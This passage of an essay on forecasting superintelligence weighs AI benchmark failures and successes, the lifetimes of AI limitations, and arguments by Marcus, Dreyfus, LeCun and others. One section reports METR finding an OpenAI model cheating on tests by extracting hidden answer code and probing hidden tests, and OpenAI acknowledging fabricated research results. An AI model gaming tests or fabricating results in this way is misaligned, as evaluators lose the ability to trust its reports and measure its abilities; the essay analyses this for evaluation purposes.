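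*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It labels the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution won't work, and still finds the same collapse. The collapse follows a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove this problem, because the full solution still needs every move to be right.

Shojaee and colleagues object that the collapse remained when they removed the randomness from R1's choice of words. But a model that always picks its most likely next word still makes a mistake whenever that word is wrong. Their stronger objection is that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though they got past move 100 with ten. This suggests that the error rate per move isn't constant and may rise with the size of the puzzle.

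If accumulated errors are the main problem, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes about a million steps. Success at that scale is strong evidence that the collapse at eight disks is not a barrier for every system built on language models.

The original finding still shows that reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, became unreliable at long, exact procedures well before they ran out of space, even when given the algorithm. This limitation is real but much smaller than the title suggests. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would write out 255 moves without a mistake. They also chose models partly because they could read the intermediate reasoning, and stronger models were already available. Lawsen's trials included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

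### The same checks for successes

A success can mislead as well, if the model has seen the questions, the grader is faulty or the model cheats.

Shojaee and colleagues found a possible case of the first problem in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse. The most likely explanation is that some of the 2024 questions, or close copies, were in the training data.

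Training on similar problems can raise a model's test score even if the model never saw the exact questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's tests had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range in which the best models were advancing in 2025. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company that trained its models heavily on such problems for commercial reasons would raise their scores on METR's tests without improving them as much elsewhere.

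Graders can be too generous as well as too harsh. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still have problems that would lead a colleague to reject it.

Cheating caused the most trouble in METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In documentation quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated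 research results.

METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
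| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

None of these three figures is a good measure of competence. The standard rule counts cheating as failure, though the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it never did. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks anyway. Better elicitation might help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

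METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment is sensible, but it isn't new evidence that the trend is continuing, because METR used the trend to reach it. METR's agreement with OpenAI also required OpenAI to approve the post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

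### How the checks change the likelihood ratio

The 30% and 78% in the earlier example were chances that the models lack the ability, with and without superintelligence by 2030. A critic only observes a reported failure, which could also come from a bad test:

chance of a reported failure = chance the model lacks the ability + (chance it has the ability × chance the test fails it anyway)

Suppose the test has a 50% chance of failing a capable model. The two chances of a reported failure then become 65% and 89%, and their ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.73. The same reasoning works for successes, using the chance that a model without the ability would pass. The table starts from a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and all the numbers are again invented.

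| Chance that the test gives the wrong result | Ratio for a failure | 20% becomes | Ratio for a success | 20% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.38 | 9% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.73 | 15% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

A failure on an impossible puzzle belongs in the bottom row. Learning that the puzzle was impossible only returns the forecast to 20%, so debunking the failure isn't evidence for superintelligence. But when a model passes after being given more space or better tools, that is a success, and it deserves a ratio above one if it holds up under the checks for successes.

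If people fail under the same conditions, the likelihood ratio should also move towards one, because the failure no longer distinguishes current AI from human ability. The failure may still be some evidence, since a superintelligence would have to do better than people. If only an old model has been tested, its failure is weak evidence about AI in 2030 until someone tests a current model.

A failure that persists despite rewording, generous budgets and further training gets the full ratio of 0.38, or a lower one if developers have tried hard to fix it. Such a failure could also count against the present method. The Tower of Hanoi result doesn't qualify, because the models that failed at the puzzle with eight disks could apparently write a program that solves it with 15.

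## How to estimate how long a limitation will last

Even a failure that survives those checks matters little to a forecast for 2030 if developers will have fixed it by 2028. One way to estimate how long a limitation will last is to look at how long earlier ones did. Past cases of "AI cannot do X" form a reference class from which to take a base rate. The table below has twelve such cases, each timed from when someone publicly named the limitation to when a system scored about 90% or answered every question that a tester tried.

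Seven of the cases are tests with fixed questions. The oldest is the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that came up on Yudkowsky's panel. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a test of understanding, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). No program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016, but one scored 90.1% in November 2019.

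Two more are sets of questions from Marcus. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, showed OpenAI's GPT-2 failing at simple problems. When told that someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put about 80 questions to GPT-3, most of them at two settings. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists the 157 results, 45% of which were successes. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, a 2023 post, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the questions its author tried.

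The other four tests are newer:

- GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, changes the names and numbers in school maths problems to see whether accuracy drops.
- ARC-AGI-1, by François Chollet, asks for the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has verified a score of 98%.
- ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize gives a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context. The table uses the first figure, which allows a fair comparison between companies.
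- FrontierMath Tier 4, by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports a score of 97.6% on a corrected version.

(ARC-AGI-2 is missing because it uses the same kind of puzzle as ARC-AGI-1 and would count nearly the same limitation twice.)

The remaining five cases are broad weaknesses. Adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013, are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues named in 2023, is the failure to recall a fact in the reverse of the order used in training. The third weakness is difficulty learning on the job. McCloskey and Cohen showed an early sign of it in 1989, when a network learning new sums forgot the old ones. The last two are confident false statements and household robotics.

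| Limitation | Who named it, and when | Result then | Latest state | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning on the job | McCloskey and Cohen, 1989 | New sums erased old ones | Stands; agents partly get round it with saved files | 37+ |
| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2010 | Near chance as late as 2016 | Fell November 2019 (90.1%) | 9 |
| Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Invisible changes fooled image classifiers | Stands; no general defence | 12+ |
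| Household robotics | A researcher on Yudkowsky's panel, 2017 | No robot could reliably put away dishes | Stands, November 2026 | 9+ |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, November 2019 | About 20% in the first contest | Fell by early 2026 (98%) | 6.3 |
| Marcus's GPT-2 questions | Marcus, January 2020 | 20.6% on a related pilot test | Fell March 2023 (all those tried) | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 questions | Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | 45% | Fell March 2023 (all those tried) | 2.6 |
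| Confident false statements | Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | No score | Stands, June 2026 | 5.8+ |
| Reversal curse | Berglund and colleagues, September 2023 | Near 0% | Stands under standard training, April 2026 | 2.6+ |
| GSM-Symbolic | Mirzadeh and colleagues, October 2024 | An irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65% | Smaller, but similar tests still show it in 2026 | 1.2+ |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, July 2025 | About 5% | Fell September 2026 (97.6%) | 1.2 |
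| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | 0.5+ |

### Estimating a median when some limits still stand

Seven of the twelve limitations still held when someone last checked. These cases are censored, meaning we know only the minimum time they lasted. The five limitations that ended had a median lifetime of 3.2 years, but using only those five gives too low an estimate, because longer-lasting limitations are less likely to have ended yet.

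We don't know how long AI's current limitations will last, just as medical researchers don't know how long patients who are still alive when a trial ends will live. Researchers handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which can also be applied to limitations. For each age at which AI overcame a limitation, the method takes all the limitations that had lasted at least that long and calculates the share that lasted longer. Multiplying these shares up to a given age estimates the share of all limitations that last beyond it.

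| Age | What fell | Cases that had lasted this long | Share that survived | Running share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 years | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 2.6 years | GPT-3 questions | 9 | 8/9 | 81% |
| 3.2 years | GPT-2 questions | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 6.3 years | ARC-AGI-1 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 9 years | Winograd schemas | 4 | 3/4 | 42% |

ARC-AGI-3 is too young to count in any row, so the first row has eleven cases. GSM-Symbolic counts only in the first row, because nobody knows yet whether it will last 2.6 years. The running share falls below half at nine years, so the median lifetime is about nine years, nearly three times the estimate from the fallen cases alone.

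Twelve hand-picked cases can't support a precise estimate. The median would drop to 6.3 years if we counted ARC-AGI-3 as overcome because of the 99.9% result, and the reversal curse as overcome because special training reduces it.

The running shares also give the chance that an old limitation will last longer. Marcus and Davis complained about GPT-3's confident false statements in 2020. OpenAI still acknowledged fabricated research results from GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so this limitation has lasted almost six years. About 60% of limitations that last six years (42 divided by 69) will last more than nine, which here means past the summer of 2029. If superintelligence requires a fix for this problem, the chance of superintelligence by then is at most about 40% on these figures. The chance could be higher, because AI that does AI research might clear obstacles much faster than people have.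 This estimate has almost no bearing on whether superintelligence will eventually come.

### Why tests fall faster than weaknesses

All five limitations that have been overcome were tests with fixed questions. The median lifetime of the seven tests is 3.2 years, but the five broad weaknesses have no median yet because none has been overcome. So a low score on a new benchmark is much weaker evidence about 2030 than a broad weakness that has already lasted many years.

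AI models learn to pass tests quickly partly because of how people choose the tests. A benchmark is of little or no use to developers if every model scores 100% or will score zero for the next twenty years. Designers therefore pick problems just beyond what current models can do, which are the ones models are most likely to solve next. When Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3, they similarly wrote questions they expected to be hard, then dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

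Levesque aimed further ahead, and his test lasted longer, but scores on it then rose suddenly. In 2018, systems based on Google's language model BERT did no better on a version of the Winograd test than a program that always guessed the most common answer. The 90.1% score came the following year. So a score near chance is a poor guide to how much longer a limitation will last.

A system can also pass a test and still have the weakness the test was meant to detect. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", which Marcus wrote with Davis, Leora Morgenstern and others, concludes that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to develop the challenge. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever brute-force tricks for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding, so this objection was raised before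 systems passed the test.

The reversal curse is a clearer example, because researchers have looked inside the models that pass reversal tests. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*" may be unable to answer when asked who directed *A Journey through Time*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the answer to the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. "All dogs are mammals" doesn't imply that all mammals are dogs. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that training on facts in both orders largely removes the problem.

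Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried another remedy on small models. Standard training left them near 0% on reversed questions. The researchers then hid parts of each sentence during training and made the model fill them in, which raised accuracy on invented celebrities to 45% in one kind of model and 86% in another. But accuracy went back to zero if the model never had to fill in the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the forward and reversed versions of a fact were about as far apart as two unrelated facts, or at best two facts about the same person. The models seem to have stored a second fact instead of learning that the two are equivalent, even though the limitation would look solved or nearly solved from test scores alone.

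### Learning after training

Lists like this one rarely include weaknesses that are hard to score, and difficulty learning on the job may be the most important of these. A new employee is usually much better at the work after six months. A language model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still learn from its context, the text in front of it during a session, and it can save notes and programs for later. Measuring how well this works would require following a system through months of real work, which costs far more than asking it a set of questions.

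*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) provides some evidence that agents can accumulate skills and pass them on without any change to their weights, at least across 80 similar exercises. Six coding agents worked through 80 problems in each of four obscure programming languages and kept their files from one problem to the next. The best agents built helper programs and reused them. When a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, was given a library based mostly on Claude Opus 4.6's helper code, it went from solving 12 problems in the language Brainfuck to solving 64. With a written description of the same strategy instead, it still solved 12. The receiving model has to be good enough to use the library, though. Haiku 4.5, which is weaker still, improved only from 4 to 7.

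A developer could instead keep training the model on its daily work. McCloskey and Cohen's result is one reason this is difficult. Another is that models often use knowledge stored in their weights less flexibly than information in their context, as Coda-Forno and colleagues note. Someone who had read about Daphne Barrington that morning could answer the question in either direction, and so could a model with the sentence in its context, but a model that had only trained on the sentence might not be able to.

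### Does the underlying problem stay when the examples fall?

Marcus has long argued that it doesn't matter if newer models pass the examples that older ones failed. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows it failing at something trivial, a bigger model succeeds, and critics find a new failure. Marcus answered in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that developers had fixed some of the examples but none of the general problems, such as poor physical and social reasoning.

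He had some evidence for this at the time. Alexander had taken six prompts that GPT-3 failed in 2020 and tried them on a newer version, which clearly got four right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran 80 examples and found that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Some answers got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five.

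Davis and Marcus also point out that someone who retests only the questions a model failed can't detect any decline. It is also hard to tell improvement from luck this way. A model that randomly gets each question right half the time would get at least four of six right in about a third of such retests, without having improved.

GPT-4 is harder to dismiss, because it got all 15 questions right. Readers suspected that OpenAI had trained it on Marcus's well-known examples, but one reader reworded a couple of them and it did just as well. Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. I don't think winning that bet would have shown much, because two experts could probably find lots of failures in a far better model in a day too.

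A better test needs a clear statement of the underlying problem. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus argues that the problem is that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training examples. He traces the argument to experiments with small networks that he published in 1998. In his example, English speakers know at once that the past tense of the invented verb "outgorbachev" ends in "-ed", because they have a rule that doesn't depend on having met similar verbs. Marcus thinks neural networks have no good way to acquire rules that general.

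A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* observes that defenders of this theory can explain any failure after the fact by saying the task must have been outside the training data. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which tasks are unfamiliar and compare them with familiar tasks of the same difficulty.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, because they learn by predicting the next word of Internet text. Decoding a simple cipher is a good test because the procedure is the same for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely word sequences, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

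OpenAI then trained a model called o1 specifically to reason. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher was 92% for the most likely messages and 47% for the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between likely and unlikely messages had grown slightly, from 38 points to 45. On rare versions of common tasks, o1 did almost as well as on the common versions. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. When McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder, the difference between common and rare versions came back.

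The newest evidence comes from obscure programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses the number of public code repositories as a measure of a language's familiarity. Python had 684,596, Brainfuck had 2,028, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays, had 11. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. As Marcus would have predicted, no model solved more than about 11% in the obscure languages, and three worked examples barely helped.

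Three months later, Sharma and colleagues let agents edit files and run their code any number of times. GPT-5.4, which had also taken the earlier test, now averaged 99.7% on four of the five languages. It often wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved dropped from 79 to 29.

Marcus could fairly claim this as support, because the model handled an unfamiliar language by working in a familiar one, and running code is the kind of symbolic help he has recommended for years. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he also cites a Tufts University study of robots solving the Tower of Hanoi. The best purely neural model solved the three-block version 34% of the time and failed with four blocks, while a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the two versions 95% and 78% of the time.

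But a forecast of superintelligence is about whole systems, including their tools, and GPT-5.4 went from near-total failure to near-total success without a new model. Familiarity doesn't explain the later results well, either. Three of the six agents solved every problem in Whitespace, a language with only 125 repositories, though most of them did much worse in Brainfuck. Brainfuck is difficult because a programmer has to keep track of many small details by hand, and the Python programs took over that work.

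These exercises are still an easy kind of novelty, because the models already knew how to solve the problems in Python and could check every attempt immediately by running it. A new scientific question usually offers neither advantage. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) also finds that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones, but that their accuracy still varies widely between versions of a simple problem that have the same structure and difficulty.

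Marcus is right that the weakness has outlasted his examples, but it has become less severe. His claim in 2022 that there had been "zero qualitative change" doesn't fit the results since then. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), he conceded that one could argue reliability is improving. He also claims that nobody who understands the problem can think human-level AI is close, but this assumes that the problem will last. Its age is some evidence that it will, but for most of the years since 1998, researchers had tiny networks and little money, so those years are a poor guide to the next five.

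### The induction from past obstacles

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the history of AI that if obstacles to superintelligence remain, researchers will probably overcome them, though nobody knows how soon. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists problems that once looked hard. Computers struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, until a neural network called AlexNet made a breakthrough in 2012. AI beat a top Go player in 2016 and was writing fluent text in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the field has been good at overcoming obstacles and now has far more people and money, with over twenty times as much private investment in 2025 as in 2012.

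Yudkowsky and Soares's examples correct a bias in the table of twelve. All the broad weaknesses in the table remain, partly because critics cite weaknesses that AI still has. Recognising objects and holding a conversation were broad weaknesses too, and AI has largely overcome them. But Yudkowsky and Soares's list has the opposite bias, because they chose obstacles that researchers overcame. It omits adversarial examples, for instance, which are about as old as AlexNet and still a problem.

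The cases cited by people who argue from AI's past successes also suggest long waits. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, it took another 19 years for a program to beat a top Go player. Past successes therefore support a forecast of eventual success much better than a forecast of success by 2030. The growth in money and researchers may shorten the waits, but we can't tell by how much from a list of past successes.

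Superintelligence may also require researchers to overcome every remaining obstacle. As a hypothetical example, if five independent obstacles each had an 80% chance of being overcome by 2040, the chance of overcoming all five by then would be only about a third. The chance would be higher if the obstacles shared a cause, since one advance could then remove several at once.

Finally, no record of past successes can show that every obstacle is temporary. A permanent obstacle would look the same today as one that will be overcome in 2060, because both would be censored cases. To tell them apart, we would need to know why each obstacle exists.

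## How to tell a limit of one method from a limit on all machines

A propeller becomes very inefficient once its tips approach the speed of sound, so no propeller plane will ever cruise at twice that speed. Jets have flown that fast since the 1950s. An engineer who worked out the limit in 1940 would have been right about propellers but wrong to conclude that nobody would ever fly that fast.

Critics of language models can make the same mistake. To avoid it, split the forecast into two paths. Either the current method reaches superintelligence by the date in question, or it doesn't and a successor does:

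chance of superintelligence by a date = chance that the current method suffices + (chance that it does not × chance that a successor is found in time)

Suppose someone gives the current method a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence by 2045 and thinks that, if it fails, researchers have a 60% chance of finding a successor in time. (These numbers are invented too.) Her total probability of superintelligence by 2045 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. She then reads a convincing critique of language models and cuts the 50% to 10%. Her total falls only to 64%. If she had given a successor a 20% chance, the same critique would have cut her total from 60% to 28%.

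| Chance of a successor in time | Total before the critique | Total after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 38 points |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 32 points |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 2 points |

The forecast falls by 40 points multiplied by the chance that no successor to the current method arrives in time. A good argument against the current method should therefore lower a forecast for four years from now a lot, because there is little time to find a successor. Even if Marcus is entirely right that neural networks generalise badly, the forecast that superintelligence will eventually arrive would hardly change, because there may be centuries to find another method.

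The two paths aren't independent, though. If language models fail because nobody knows how to make a machine learn from experience, a successor may fail for the same reason. Investors might also give up on AI altogether. If the chance of a successor fell from 60% to 40% along with the first figure, the total would drop to 46%. But a failure could help a successor if money and talent moved to neglected ideas.

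An argument about the current method also needs to define it the same way throughout. An agent that writes and runs programs could count as a language model or as a successor to one. The total probability of reaching superintelligence, through the current method or a successor, should be the same either way. But some critics define the current method as a bare language model when they argue that it will fail, then dismiss agents with tools as "just language models" when someone proposes them as a successor. This excludes the most capable systems of 2026 from both categories.

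### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of one method, but wrong to extend them to machines in general. In 1965, when most AI researchers were programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, he argued in a RAND Corporation paper, "Alchemy and AI", that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and unconscious processes to recognise objects, and that computers work too differently to do the same. He also noticed that AI research repeatedly went from early success to grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls these criticisms remarkably prescient, especially from someone with no background in computing.

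But Dreyfus went further and suggested that computers might be near the boundary of their abilities, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, digital computers later beat everyone at chess, produced understandable translations and won the quiz show Jeopardy.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) explains why the broader conclusion didn't follow. Dreyfus objected to the idea that the brain follows symbolic rules. He could accept that the brain is some other kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers can build such mechanisms too, or simulate them on a digital computer, the type of machine Dreyfus had dismissed. Today's neural networks, which succeeded the symbolic method, run this way. His argument justified assigning a very low probability of success to the symbolic method, but he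 had no comparable argument about neural networks.

Dreyfus's more specific claims have held up worst. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play table tennis against people. But anyone in 1965 who expected human-level AI by 1985 would have done well to listen to Dreyfus, because the successor to the approach he criticized took about half a century to work well.

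Dreyfus later accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal. He took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, and compared people who make this mistake to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing to climb.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that progress guarantees eventual success. But Dreyfus went too far when he concluded that there was no reason to think AI was making progress at all. If failure at early tasks would have been evidence against eventual success, then success at those tasks must be some evidence for it.

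Anyone who compares the current method to climbing a hill also needs some idea of where the method will stop improving. Alexander grants that the improvement from one GPT model to the next will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling argument that it will do so just short of human ability. That is fair, though he also has no argument that it will level off far above human ability. The further today's systems are from superintelligence, the more likely the current method is to stop improving before it gets there.

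### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models are doomed because their errors compound. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same arithmetic may explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi.

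A system's success on long tasks depends on how many of its mistakes it repairs, as well as how many it makes. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake would complete 1,000 steps correctly only 0.004% of the time. If it repaired 90% of its errors, it would succeed 37% of the time. If it repaired 99%, only one step in 10,000 would go permanently wrong, and it would succeed about 90% of the time.

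Repairing errors only postpones the problem, however. The system that repairs 99% of its errors would be back to a success rate of about 0.005% on a task of 100,000 steps. Longer tasks need better checking, and the question is how quickly the resources needed for that checking grow.

If several copies of a system vote on every step and their errors are independent, the number of copies needed grows slowly with the length of the task. When each copy is right 99% of the time, three copies would complete 1,000 steps about 74% of the time, and five would do it 99% of the time. Nine copies would complete a million steps 99% of the time. The million-step solution to Tower of Hanoi used this kind of voting. But voting doesn't help if all the copies make the same mistake, as they would if they had all learned the same false belief.

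LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for some tasks than for others. A compiler rejects many faulty programs and a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so an agent can find those errors and try again. It has no comparable way to learn that it has spent three months on the wrong research question. People have this problem too, and the formula, taken literally, would rule out human science. A human mathematician who is 99% reliable at each step can still finish a long proof because she and her colleagues check it.

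### Two results about false statements

Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model will sometimes produce false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. They list every possible model and every possible question. Then they imagine a world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. In that world, every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

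This argument applies to any computer program, not just language models, so it establishes a limit on all computers. If brains are computable, it also applies to people, including the most brilliant. But the limit is extremely weak. The correct answers in the proof are chosen to make the models fail, and may have nothing to do with medicine, law or any other subject people ask about. The proof also puts no lower bound on how often a model is wrong about ordinary questions, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

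In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published a more informative result about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has seen too little data to tell the true date from other plausible ones.

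Later training could teach the model to admit this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. A test that gives one point for a right answer, and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", always rewards guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, a model would do better to answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, since a system could look up the answers it has stored and say "I don't know" to everything else. They explain why a certain kind of training produces false statements and suggest how to change that training. So there is some reason to think that the current method could largely overcome this weakness, even though it has lasted since at least 2020. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed change is enough.

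### Proofs that no computer could do it

The best-known argument for a limit on all computers uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to write a sentence, G, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, such that G is true exactly when the rules can't prove it. If the rules proved G, G would be false. So if the rules prove only true sentences, they can't prove G, and G is true. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true but a computer that follows the rules can't, so the mind isn't a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument.

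One problem with Lucas's argument is that a person knows G is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. Nobody knows this about a large AI system or about her own brain. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument also tacitly assumes a real program resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Real programs run out of time and contradict themselves, much as people do. The argument also sets no limit on how well a machine could do science or run a company.

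Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if he were right, the limit would apply to computers and not to all machines. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes. Nobody knows how to build one, so superintelligence by 2035 would be much less likely if Penrose were right, but it would still be possible eventually.

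*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar theorem, that no system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, and a trusted system is one whose accuracy people take for granted. Any system that is both is unable to solve some problems in planning or program checking that a person can provably solve. But "human-level" here means matching people on every such problem, and the theorem doesn't apply to systems that are occasionally wrong, as every human expert is.

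Another argument is that even if a computer could have a mind like ours, no one could find the right program. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish a large case.

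"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to find a program, below some maximum length, that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. The paper connects her task to one already known to be intractable. In that task, someone sees inputs labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning machine, she could run it on the labels and check whether it predicted them better than chance. The paper concludes that no such machine can exist, because the labelling task is intractable.

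*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia, the proof's hypothetical engineer, needs a machine that can learn human behaviour, but the proof only rules out a machine that can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some such patterns are unlearnable, including the output of certain codes designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour has far more structure than that; a chess player's moves, for example, have to obey the rules of chess.

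Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour in it with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The proof works just as well after this change, so it would imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would also imply that no computer can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

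One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information beyond recognition. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and a machine given the written steps might learn the task easily. If the steps are hidden, the machine's failure may be uninteresting, because nobody could predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key, and general intelligence doesn't require that ability.

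He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Debunking the proof only returns a forecast to where it was before the proof, as with the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain is made of ordinary matter and is generally intelligent, so no law of physics forbids general intelligence. Chalmers builds two arguments on this. He first argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour), and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

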